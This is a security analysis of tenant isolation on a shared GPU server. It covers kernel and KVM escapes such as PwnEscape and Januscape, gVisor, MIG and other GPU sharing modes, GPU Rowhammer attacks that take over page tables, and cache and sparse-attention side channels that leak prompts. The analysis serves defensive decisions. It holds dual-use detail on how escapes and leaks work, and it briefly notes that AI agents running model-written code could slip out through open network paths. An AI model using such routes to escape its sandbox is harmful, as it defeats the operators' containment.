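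XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools, found CVE-2026-72018 using an AI system that did most of the work, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Human reviewers had largely ignored the code because it used to run only on mainframes. XBOW turned a 16-byte write into root access but withheld the details, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that attackers could use the flaw to escape from a container. In August, the AI security company Depthfirst disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-80521, which it says lets attackers escape from containers. Ubuntu 26.04 still had no fix weeks later.

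Depthfirst argues that containers are no longer a security boundary, and cites 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That number makes the problem look worse than it is, because the kernel's developers give CVE numbers to many ordinary bug fixes that nobody could use to break out of a container. The delay before fixes arrive is better evidence. AWS published its Copy Fail bulletin on 6 May and, for this family of flaws, planned new machine images for two of its container services by 19 May and patches for a third, Fargate, by 25 May (AWS, 2026). During such a delay, an attacker with a working exploit can use it against any tenant whose provider relies on the kernel alone to separate tenants.

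### Intercepting system calls with gVisor

gVisor gives the container a kernel of its own, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor's kernel handles it and asks the host's kernel for help only when it must, through a much smaller set of calls. To attack the host's kernel, a tenant would normally have to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw that those remaining calls can reach. If gVisor does not offer the sockets behind Copy Fail, for example, a container cannot open them even on an unpatched host.

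gVisor's approach works less well for GPUs. It can imitate files and sockets in software but not a GPU, so its driver proxy passes the container's commands to the host's driver. The proxy rejects commands it does not recognise, which keeps some of the driver's code out of the attacker's reach. An attacker can still exploit flaws in how the driver handles accepted commands, and the driver runs with full privileges in the host's kernel.

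gVisor may also fail to protect against flaws like NVIDIAScape. If the operator uses the same vulnerable hook to prepare a gVisor container, the malicious library runs on the host before gVisor has handled any of the tenant's system calls.

The proxy also makes updates harder. Commands can change between driver versions, so gVisor has to support the exact version on the host. When NVIDIA publishes a security update, the operator may have to wait for gVisor to support it, and the old driver remains exposed in the meantime. System calls also take longer under gVisor. A model that spends most of its time computing on the GPU may hardly slow down, while a program that reads many small files will slow down more.

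### Virtual machines and their escapes

In a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU, the customer runs their own kernel and driver. Exploiting a flaw in this driver gives them control only of a kernel they already control, and escaping a container through a vulnerable Container Toolkit gets them only into their own virtual machine. The GPU can still read and write the host's memory without going through the processor, so a hardware unit called the IOMMU has to check these accesses and confine the GPU to the customer's part of memory.

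A sandbox provider ran the Dirty Frag exploit inside a microVM and reported in a forum post, *Dirty Frag*, that it corrupted the page cache of the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) but did not reach the host. This result is expected, because the guest has its own kernel and page cache. However, the vendor was testing its own product, and the microVM had only simple virtual devices and no GPU.

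Most Linux hosts use KVM, a hypervisor built into the kernel. CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026) stresses that KVM runs with the same privileges as the kernel's scheduler, memory management and networking. It contrasts KVM with Xen, a hypervisor that runs as a separate layer beneath Linux. With KVM, a serious flaw in any kernel code that handles the guest's data may be enough to let an attacker escape from the guest.

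Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found such a flaw in KVM itself. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) had been in the kernel for about 16 years, and Google paid him $250,000 for it. According to Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026), the attacker must be root in the guest, as any customer who controls their own virtual machine is. The host must also allow nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that most deployments skip the faulty code, but nested virtualization forces KVM to use it. Kim's published exploit crashes the host. He says he also has an unreleased exploit that runs code as root on the host.

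In November 2026, Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reported another KVM flaw, CVE-2026-99312, which lets a guest read and change the host's memory on machines with AMD processors. Linux distributions had no fixed kernels ready, and the recommended stopgap was again to turn off nested virtualization. A customer who only trains or runs models has little use for this feature, so the company can turn it off with almost no downside.

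Januscape also shows that virtual machines can create a new risk on the host. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, every account can write to /dev/kvm, the file through which programs use KVM, so an ordinary user on an unpatched host could exploit the flaw to become root. If the company installs KVM to confine its customer, it should deny the two notebook users access to this file.

### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is harder to avoid because it needs only a common kind of virtual network connection. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found it during a contest run by the cloud provider Vercel, which offered up to $1 million in total prizes for breaking out of its sandbox. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* dates the error to a 2008 kernel. The error is in the host's networking code, outside both KVM and Firecracker, the Amazon program that runs Vercel's microVMs.

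Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes a flaw in how the host handles checksums, the numbers that network packets carry for detecting transmission errors. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum to the host and specify where in the packet to write it. The host checked the packet's header first and then wrote the checksum where the guest had specified. An attacker could choose the field that records the header's length, changing it from 20 bytes to 60. The kernel relied on its earlier check and copied 60 bytes, although the whole packet was only 28 bytes long. The outgoing packet therefore included 32 bytes of the host's memory.

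At 32 bytes per packet, an attacker needs 250 packets to read a 2,000-token prompt and four to read an access key, provided that they can get the right memory next to the packet. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed the leak on its production machines, so this part of the attack worked outside the laboratory.

The evidence for the full escape is weaker. Yibelo's team used the flaw to write to kernel memory, which let them redirect the Firecracker process and run code as root on the host. They did this on their own machines, and iTnews notes that they ran Firecracker as root without its jailer, a companion program that sets up restrictions and drops root privileges before starting Firecracker. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence, though the bulletin is about a flaw in the jailer. The jailer would have limited what the attackers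 could do from the Firecracker process, but it might not have stopped them, because it relies on the kernel to enforce its rules and they could already write to kernel memory.

AWS said on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and, as iTnews quotes it, "There is no action required for customers using these services." The statement covers the boundaries AWS maintains itself. Vercel, however, rents whole physical machines from EC2 and runs its own KVM and Firecracker on them, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. A company that does the same has to patch its own kernels. AWS listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, and Gerke names 6.12.113, 6.18.57 and 7.2.11 among the fixed ones. The developer responsible for the fix regards it as an additional safeguard, with a broader check of packet data still to come.

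There were no confirmed attacks using PwnEscape by the time of these reports. But Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days, with help from an AI model that cost them less than $700. A researcher at another company said he had rediscovered it with an AI assistant in under two hours, after seeing little more than the announcement of the reward. Operators therefore can't assume they have weeks to patch before attackers work out the details.

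PwnEscape raises the question of whether operators should still move tenants from containers to virtual machines. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer who makes videos as Low Level, had defended that advice shortly before the flaw became public. He acknowledged that Kim alone had found four vulnerabilities in KVM, but argued that hypervisors expose less code than the Linux kernel, which he believes contains orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities. *Dirty Frag* makes the same case, saying that an attacker would have to break either Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of code, or KVM.

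PwnEscape broke neither, so that count is incomplete. The boundary also includes the host's networking code and any other host kernel code that processes the guest's data. Virtual machines still compare favourably with containers. A program in a container also sends its packets through the host's networking code, and it can make hundreds of system calls to the host's kernel, while a program in a virtual machine makes those calls only to the guest's kernel. Two of the three virtual-machine escapes described here also require nested virtualization, which the operator can turn off. Virtual machines are the better boundary for a customer who controls their own software, but the operator still has to patch the host's kernel just as promptly.

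### What each boundary costs

Patching the kernel on a shared host usually interrupts every tenant because the host has to restart before the new kernel takes effect. The company's model also goes offline and has to load its weights again. Some providers postponed the restart for PwnEscape. Clubic reports that Hetzner installed a temporary filter in the running kernel, while Netcup began restarting its servers. Workarounds can have drawbacks too. For a different Firecracker flaw, CVE-2026-5747, AWS (2026) suggested switching to an older way of connecting virtual devices but warned that this could slow data transfer.

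If a virtual machine has a GPU, the host must also reserve all of the guest's memory, including the parts the customer is not using, because the GPU may access any of it at any moment. The customer or the company must maintain a second operating system and driver. On the example host, the telemetry exporter could no longer monitor the seventh GPU, because the host's driver would no longer operate it.

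With a separate host, the customer shares no kernel, driver or memory with the company's model, and the company can restart the two hosts at different times. The hosts may still share a network, storage and administrators, and a customer with a stolen storage key could get the weights without escaping from their own host. The cost depends on the machine's size. An eight-GPU host for a customer who needs one GPU would leave seven for the company to fill, so a smaller machine makes more sense.

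### The choice for the example host

The company should move the customer into a virtual machine and pass the seventh GPU through to it. This customer already rents the whole GPU, so the usual objection to passthrough, that nobody else can use the GPU, doesn't apply. The company should run a kernel with the PwnEscape fix, turn off nested virtualization and restrict access to /dev/kvm. If the network card can present itself as several devices, the company could also assign one of them to the virtual machine. The customer's packets would then bypass the host's networking code, where PwnEscape occurred.

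The notebook users need a boundary as well, because their accounts are on the host. The company could put both notebooks in a second virtual machine with the eighth GPU and remove the two accounts from the host. The users would still share a kernel and a GPU, which is acceptable if they trust each other. Otherwise the company also has to separate them on the GPU.

Model-written code needs no GPU, so the company can move it from its container to a microVM or run the container under gVisor. The company should also restrict the code's network connections. Vercel warns that an AI agent may not need to break out of its virtual machine if the operator has left open even one network path that should be closed. The exporter can stay in an ordinary container if it does not run as root, use privileged mode or have access to the container engine's socket.

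After these changes, only the company's own software and its two administrators would run programs directly on the host. A single flaw in the hypervisor or kernel could still give the customer access to the weights. If losing the weights would cost the company far more than a small server, it should give the customer a separate host.

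## Choosing how tenants share a GPU

A virtual machine would keep the two notebook users away from the company's model, but both would still run programs on the eighth GPU. How well the GPU keeps their data apart depends on how they share it. NVIDIA offers four sharing modes: time-slicing, the Multi-Process Service (MPS), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) and virtual GPUs. An operator can also give each tenant a whole GPU.

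### What each mode separates

In every mode, a program on the GPU works with virtual addresses. The GPU's memory management unit looks up each address in page tables to find the data's physical location. As Lin, Yan and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* (2026), the driver builds separate page tables for each process and keeps them in the GPU's memory. A process can normally reach only the memory listed in its page tables.

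With time-slicing, the GPU runs one process for a moment, saves its state and switches to another. This happens by default when two processes use the same GPU. Neither process has memory reserved for it, so one notebook user can use up the GPU's memory and make another user's program fail.

MPS runs several processes on a GPU at once, so small jobs can use compute units that one job would leave idle. Each process has its own address space on NVIDIA GPUs from the Volta generation (2017) onwards, while on older cards all processes share one. The operator can limit how much memory and computing power each process uses. NVIDIA designed MPS for cooperating programs, and a fatal fault in one stops all the others on that GPU. But according to Lin and colleagues, operators also use it to share a GPU between different users' containers.

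MIG splits a GPU in hardware into up to seven instances. Each instance has its own compute units, its own part of the main cache, and its own memory with a separate path to it. Few cards support MIG, and most that do are made for data centres.

A virtual GPU is a share of a card, which software on the host assigns to a virtual machine. Each virtual machine runs its own driver and gets a fixed amount of the card's memory. The virtual machines take turns on the compute units, unless the operator builds each virtual GPU on a MIG instance.

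| Mode | Address space | Memory | Main cache | Compute units | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate for each process | One pool, with no limits by default | Shared | Shared in turns | An ordinary crash stops one program, a GPU reset stops all |
| MPS | Separate since Volta | One pool, with optional limits | Shared | Shared at the same time, with optional limits | A fatal fault stops every program under MPS |
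| MIG | Separate | A fixed part, with its own memory controllers | A separate part | Separate | Usually confined to one instance, but a GPU reset stops all |
| Virtual GPU without MIG | Separate | A fixed part | Shared | Shared in turns | Usually confined to one virtual machine, but a GPU reset stops all |
| Whole GPU | One tenant only | One tenant only | One tenant only | One tenant only | Other GPUs keep running |

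Under time-slicing and MPS, tenants' data sits in the same memory chips, separated almost entirely by page tables. Software also assigns each virtual GPU its fixed share of memory, unless the virtual GPU runs on top of MIG. The two notebook users would therefore depend on the driver filling in the page tables correctly and on nothing changing them afterwards. Tenants that share a cache or compute units may also learn something about each other from timing.

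Tenants also share software above the GPU. Those in containers on one host use the same driver, even if each has a whole GPU. Virtual GPUs give each tenant its own driver, but all tenants on a card still share the host software that divides it.

### What a device file permission controls

Permissions on the GPU's device files control only whether a program can access the driver. They don't limit how much GPU memory the program can fill, how long it can occupy the compute units, or which of the driver's flaws it can try to exploit.

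Both notebook users need access to the eighth GPU, so the company has to let both accounts open that GPU's device file. The file's permissions therefore cannot separate the two users. MIG is a partial exception, because the driver creates additional files for each instance and the operator can give a container access to only one instance's files.

Refusing permission altogether is more useful because it keeps a program away from the driver's flaws. NVIDIA's driver bulletin of May 2026 lists one, CVE-2026-24187, in which the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. The flaw has a local attack vector and a score of 8.8. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, a local flaw can score above 8.4 only if the damage crosses into another security authority, so an attacker could affect more than the program they started from.

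In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier to a financial company asked whether it had to install the fix on servers with no outside connection. A closed network doesn't protect those servers from people who are already allowed to run GPU programs on them.

### LeftoverLocals and uncleared memory

Even with correct page tables, one tenant's data can leak to another if the GPU does not clear memory between their programs. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a leak, called *LeftoverLocals*. It affects local memory, a small, fast store inside the compute units where a program keeps the numbers it is working on. On affected GPUs, these numbers stayed in local memory after a program ended, and the next program could read them. The attacker needed only permission to run programs on the GPU, and the leak also worked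 between containers.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT while another user chatted with a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker recovered about 5.5 MB each time a program ran on the GPU, which added up to about 181 MB per query. Much of this was pieces of the model's weights, which were enough to identify the model. Because the model was public, the attacker could download the rest.

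To choose each token of the user's answer, the model multiplies a final list of numbers, here about 4 KB, by a weight matrix of about 128 MB. The matrix was too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker already had it from the public model. The list fitted into local memory, so the attacker could steal all of it and repeat the multiplication to get the token.

The stolen text was easy to understand despite some repeated, missing or wrong words. However, the researchers had modified llama.cpp, the inference program they attacked, replacing its matrix multiplication with a more typical version that kept the whole list in local memory. They expected the attack to work on many other models with some adjustment. It would be harder against the company's private model, because the attacker would not have the final weight matrix.

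Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers did not find the leak on the Intel hardware they tested.

The fixes available in January 2024 were incomplete:

- Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked.
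- Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices.
- Imagination had released a fix in December 2023.
- AMD's devices remained affected while the company looked for a solution.

Programmers could also protect their own software by overwriting local memory at the end of each GPU program. This is hard to do reliably, because a compiler may remove the overwriting as useless work, and much of the code that runs on a GPU comes from libraries.

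These statements don't guarantee that GPUs clear their memory today. NVIDIA's statement covered one kind of leak on the devices of that time. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA's cards may have been unaffected because researchers had earlier found them leaking memory between processes, which implies that NVIDIA had to add the clearing. An operator can test a particular card and driver with two small programs, one that fills local memory with a known value and another that then looks for it. A card that passes could still leak from its main memory, which this test does not examine.

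Data left in local memory can leak from one tenant to the next when they use the same compute units in turn, as they do under time-slicing. MIG gives each tenant separate compute units, so the risk arises mainly when the operator reassigns an instance.

### How Rowhammer changes a page table

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data in memory without writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each time a program reads from a row, the chip opens that row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens a row often enough within a short time, a bit in a neighbouring row can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

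Memory chips restore the charge in every row at regular intervals, every 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation GPUs. An attacker has to flip a bit before its row is next restored. Many chips also track which rows a program opens unusually often and restore the neighbouring rows early. Attackers get around this by opening many other rows as decoys, so that the chip fails to track the row that causes the flip.

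Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first demonstration on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, an Ampere-generation workstation card from NVIDIA. The researchers used such flips to damage models' weights, which made the models less accurate.

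Page tables are a better target because they decide what a program may access. An entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page, a block of memory of at least 4 KB. The memory management unit multiplies this number by 4,096 to find the page's address. If bit number k of the page number flips, counting from zero, the address changes by

4,096 × 2^k bytes.

A flip in bit 9 therefore moves the address by 2 MB, and a flip in bit 20 moves it by 4 GB. The program keeps using the same virtual address but now reaches a different part of memory, which may belong to another tenant.

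Correct permissions don't prevent this, because the driver applies them only when it writes the entry. The memory management unit has no record of what the driver originally allowed, so it treats the changed entry as valid. The attacker can therefore reach memory that nobody gave them, even if the operator set every file permission correctly and the driver's code has no flaws.

A single bit flip usually makes a page table entry point to a page of little use to the attacker. Attackers therefore try to make the entry point to another of their own page tables, which they can then edit like ordinary data to give themselves access to any page in GPU memory. Each entry also records whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so they can try to reach host memory in the same way.

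### Attacks on GPU page tables in 2026

Three teams published attacks on GPU page tables in the first half of 2026. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000 that several processes shared by time-slicing, with error correction turned off. The driver normally keeps its first page tables far from users' data, so the team had to find a way to get the driver to place new ones beside memory rows they could hammer. After that, an ordinary GPU program could read and write all of the card's memory.

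They used this access to steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for neural networks. This lowered the accuracy of the models they tested from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so an operator who checked only the weights would not have found the cause.

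GDDRHammer, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, attacks each row from both sides and causes many more bit flips. GeForge changes a page directory, a table that points to other page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an "RTX 6000", which appears to be the A6000.

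In August, the Toronto group published a much stronger attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks were inefficient because they opened the decoy rows as often as the row next to the target, and because the GPU merged many repeated requests into one. The new attack avoided the merging and opened the important rows up to 6.6 times as often. On the A6000, again without error correction, an ordinary program could take control of the host in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

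| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips found | Host takeover shown with the IOMMU on | Shown with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 2 per bank | Not attempted | No |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 1,171 and 202 in total | No | No |
| GDDRHammer | RTX 3060, A6000 | 95 or 129 per bank on the A6000 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 4,548 to 23,597 per bank | Yes | Yes, on the A6000 |

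Lin and colleagues cite 94.8 flips per bank from the GDDRHammer paper, while TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports an average of 129 for the same attack. The difference matters little because both figures are far below GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank on the same card.

Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, describes GDDRHammer as a threat to Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, but says the demonstrations covered only the RTX 3060 and the A6000, both Ampere cards. The GPUThor team later tested several Ada cards and found no bit flips. These attacks need no physical access, and Sims reports no known use of Rowhammer on GPUs outside research.

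### What the IOMMU stops

The IOMMU limits which host memory the GPU can reach but does not protect the GPU's own memory. If a notebook user takes over the page tables on a shared GPU, they can read the other user's data whether the IOMMU is on or off.

Turning on the IOMMU makes it harder for an attacker to get from the GPU to the host. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host by having the GPU write directly to the kernel's memory, which is possible only if the IOMMU is off. According to Lin and colleagues, it is often off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. An assessor should therefore check that the IOMMU is on and that it restricts the GPU's access to host memory.

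GPUBreach got past an IOMMU that was working correctly. The GPU and its driver exchange messages through a region of host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. Lin and colleagues used the GPU to corrupt data in that region. The driver trusted the data and so wrote to other parts of the Linux kernel's memory, which gave the attackers a root shell. The attack didn't need a second tenant on the GPU, so a program with a whole GPU to itself could attack the host this way if the host's own driver operated that GPU.

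This gives the company another reason to put the seventh GPU's customer in a virtual machine. GPUBreach would then corrupt the customer's own driver, and the memory the GPU can access would contain none of the host's driver data. The published attacks do not test whether an attacker could escape such a virtual machine, but GPUBreach's method would not be enough on its own.

### What error correction stops

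NVIDIA first responded to Rowhammer in July 2025 by advising operators to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores a few extra bits with each group of data and uses them to detect and repair errors. On the workstation cards, the code can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. If three bits flip, it may treat the error as a single flip, flip a fourth bit while trying to repair it, and continue without a warning.

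ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A4000 and A6000 cards with ECC off by default.

ECC worked well against the early attacks because they caused so few flips. Each group on these cards appears to hold 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among m groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

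n² / 2m.

A bank on the A6000 holds about 128 MB, or 8.4 million groups. With GDDRHammer's 95 flips per bank, the formula gives about 0.0005 double flips per bank, or one in every 1,900 banks. With GPUThor's 14,311 flips, it gives about 12 per bank. GPUThor reports an average of 13 per bank across four banks, so random chance explains the result well. Because the formula squares the number of flips, an attack that causes 150 times as many flips causes more than 20,000 times as many errors that ECC can't repair.

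With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across their four cards. When they repeated the attack on the A6000 with ECC on, the card reported 94 errors it could not correct across four banks and failed to detect one triple-flip error. They tested only the A6000 with ECC on because the other three cards were in a cloud that offered no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless says that all four cards allowed a takeover with ECC on.

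On these workstation cards, an error that ECC detects but cannot repair stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. If each reset took 18 minutes, as the team assumed from data on cloud systems, the GPU would be unavailable for almost a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours, after the ninth such error in one memory bank, the card marked itself as defective. A notebook user could therefore put a shared card out of service without reading any of the other user's data.

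Taking over the host was harder with ECC on, but still possible. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program after detecting a double flip. In that time, the program could use the damaged page table entry and write to the host's memory. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable position, as was the undetected triple flip. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and each attack after that took under two minutes.

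The IOMMU made a large difference in this experiment. The 10 milliseconds were long enough for a direct write to the kernel's memory but too short to apply GPUBreach's slower method easily, so with the IOMMU on, the team took over the host only through the triple flip. Turning on both protections reduced the usable errors on this card from 27 to one, though one was enough. The team also had the card to itself, which made it easy to predict where data would be in memory. On a busy shared GPU, other users' programs would disturb that layout.

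### Data-centre cards and NVIDIA's response

The GPUs that serve large models usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips are stacked next to the processor. Nobody has published Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with this memory. *GPUHammer* reports none on an A100 after 30 hours of hammering per bank, and Lin and colleagues found none on an A30. They also found none on three data-centre cards without HBM, the A10, L4 and L40. Their test covered 1 GB of memory on each card and used hammering patterns they had developed for the workstation cards.

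The known attacks fail on those cards, but other attacks might work. The A6000 seemed only slightly vulnerable until the team found better attack patterns, which raised the number of bit flips about 7,000-fold in a year. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other cards may have different defences that would require a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable.

No team has yet flipped a single bit on an A100, so reports that GPUThor threatens the card go further than the experiments. The Next Web repeats a report that the takeover could still work on the A100. The paper argues that a triple flip could get past the card's error-correcting code, which is similar, but only if an attacker could cause one. The A100 and later server cards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which should make it harder for one tenant to crash another's work.

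Some newer cards also correct errors inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that this correction is always on in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. The H100 is a Hopper card. The correction makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because attackers have defeated similar correction in DDR5, the memory used in ordinary computers.

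NVIDIA published a second notice in August 2026, after the Toronto team reported GPUThor to it in April. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a US network of shared computers for research, operators should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, use data-centre cards where they need more assurance, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which tenants share a GPU. NVIDIA did not assign a CVE number, so a scanner that looks for listed flaws will not report this one. A driver update alone does not remove the flaw, because it is in the hardware.

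According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This is true of most of the errors in the GPUThor experiment, but GPUBreach and the triple flip show that "block" is too strong. The researchers advise operators not to share a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. For workstation cards with GDDR6, their advice fits the evidence better than NVIDIA's position does.

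AMD has published less. AMD's *GPUHammer*, a notice about the 2025 attack, says that ECC on its GDDR6 cards will repair the damage or report it. It does not mention triple flips, which the kind of error-correcting code on NVIDIA cards can miss. All the Rowhammer attacks described here were on NVIDIA cards, so it is unknown how well AMD's cards would withstand GPUThor's method.

### The mode for the notebook users' GPU

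If the example host has H100 GPUs with 80 GB of HBM each, the company should use MIG for the notebook users. It can divide the eighth GPU into two instances with 40 GB each, one with four sevenths of the compute units and the other with three sevenths. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would fit in either instance. Neither user could fill the other's memory or read what the other's programs had left in the compute units.

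MIG also makes Rowhammer between the two users less likely to succeed, because each instance has its own memory controllers, so the two users' rows should not be next to each other. This follows from the design, and neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor tested it. An attacker could still try to change their own page tables, so the company should keep ECC and the IOMMU on.

The company would pass the eighth GPU through to the users' virtual machine, create the two instances there, and put each notebook in a container with the device files for one instance. The users must not be root in the virtual machine, because root could change how the GPU is divided. Neither user could borrow the other's half of the GPU when it was idle.

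The two users would also still share the virtual machine's kernel and driver, so a driver flaw such as CVE-2026-24187 might let one attack the other. If they work for different companies, or one must not see the other's data, each should have a separate virtual machine with a virtual GPU built on one of the MIG instances. The company would then have to license NVIDIA's virtual GPU software and keep it patched on the host.

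If the eighth GPU were an A6000, MIG would not be available. Time-slicing would be acceptable for two colleagues who could read each other's files anyway, as long as ECC and the IOMMU were on. If the users did not trust each other, the company should buy a second card.

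## Judging what a co-tenant can learn from timing

MIG would give each notebook user a separate part of the eighth GPU's memory, cache and compute units. When tenants share this hardware, one can learn about another without reading any of their data, because a program slows down when another tenant's program is using the same hardware. A leak through timing or resource use is called a side channel.

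One example is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker fills part of it with their own data, waits while the victim's program runs, and then reads the data back. A slow read means the victim's program has pushed that data out of the cache. Each part of the cache holds data from only certain memory addresses, so the attacker learns roughly which addresses the victim's program used. When those addresses depend on a user's text, the pattern of slow reads depends on that text too.

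Access controls don't stop this attack, because the attacker reads only their own memory, which page tables and file permissions rightly allow. An assessor has to look instead at which hardware the attacker shares with the victim, how much profiling the attack needs (measuring known inputs beforehand to learn each one's timing pattern), and how often the victim has to repeat the secret.

### What the restriction on performance counters achieved

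GPUs count events such as cache misses in hardware so that programmers can find out why a program is slow. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how Naghibijouybari and colleagues read these counters while a victim used the same GPU. From changes in the counts, they inferred keystrokes, visited websites and the number of neurons in a small neural network. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users.

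The driver enforces this restriction, so an attacker who controls the driver can get around it. On a GPU shared between virtual machines, Wei and colleagues installed an older driver in their own virtual machine to regain access to the counters, then inferred the settings of neural networks that another virtual machine was training. The company's customer will also control a driver, but they will have a whole GPU to themselves, so the counters would describe only their own work.

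Restricting access to GPU counters is still worthwhile. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) lists these counters among the requirements of one version of MoEcho, a 2025 attack on language models. That version should fail wherever ordinary users cannot read the counters. An assessor should check that nobody has lifted the restriction to help a developer tune a program. Even with the restriction in place, any GPU program can time its own work through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and that timing is precise enough for newer attacks.

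### Sparse attention and SparLeak

When a language model processes a token with ordinary attention, it reads the KV cache entries of all earlier tokens. Some servers save time on long prompts by using sparse attention, which reads only the entries that seem most relevant, for example the top 10%. Those entries depend on the text, so the memory pages that the GPU reads also depend on the text.

*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a GPU that the attacker and the victim share without partitioning. The attacker needs only ordinary permission to run GPU programs. The victim's server runs continuously and puts the same public text, such as the published instructions of a medical assistant, before every user's question. The attacker finds out which parts of that text the model uses and infers the private question and answer from them.

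While the model processes the prompt, the attacker uses the GPU's main cache to estimate how often the model reads each memory page that holds the public text. While the model writes its answer, the attacker uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations, to see which pages the model reads for each new token. A page covers many tokens, so the attacker uses typical patterns of sparse attention to estimate which of them the model used. Small classifiers then turn these estimates into guesses about the question and the answer.

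Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the attack identified 90.9% of the tested attributes of users' questions and 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. It picked the right illness out of 60 in 80.5% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. Its lowest accuracy was 55.2%, for choosing among eight blood types. The attack slowed the victim's server by less than 8%, a change an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

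Even with 87.3% of tokens correct, the attack is much better at revealing what a conversation is about than at stealing an exact string. It chooses each token from a fixed set that the attacker has collected from texts on the same task, so it cannot reproduce a rare name or code fragment outside that set. Longer strings are also harder to recover in full. If errors were independent, the attacker would get a ten-token passage entirely right about one time in four (0.873^10 = 0.26) and a 40-token key about once in 230 attempts.

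For profiling, the attacker needs 5,000 questions and 2,000 to 3,000 full answers. The questions take about an hour of computing and the answers take 13 to 20 hours. If the model is public, the attacker can do most of this on their own GPU. If it is private, like the company's, they have to send questions to the real server while timing it from the same GPU. Chen and colleagues found that this hardly changed the accuracy. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not prevent the attack, but the attacker then needs an account with the service as well as a place on the GPU.

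A busy server would probably be harder to attack. The method treats each short time window as one step of one answer, while vLLM advances many users' answers in the same step. If those users also share one cached copy of the public text, the attacker sees all their patterns on top of one another.

Operators can remove this leak by using ordinary attention, which reads every entry whatever the text says, but long prompts then take longer to process. Adding randomness works badly. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the selected tokens with random ones, the attack's average success on LLaMA3-8B, one of the models, fell only from 90% to 73%. The answers also became much worse. Their score on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, dropped from 0.48 to 0.16.

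### Reading tokens from the processor's cache

Even when the model runs on GPUs, the host's processor handles the input and output text. Two attacks from 2025 target the embedding table, which turns each token's ID into the list of numbers that the model works with. Both require the attacker's program and the server to share one physical copy of the table. The attacker removes an entry from the cache and later times a new read of it. A fast read means that the server has used the entry in the meantime.

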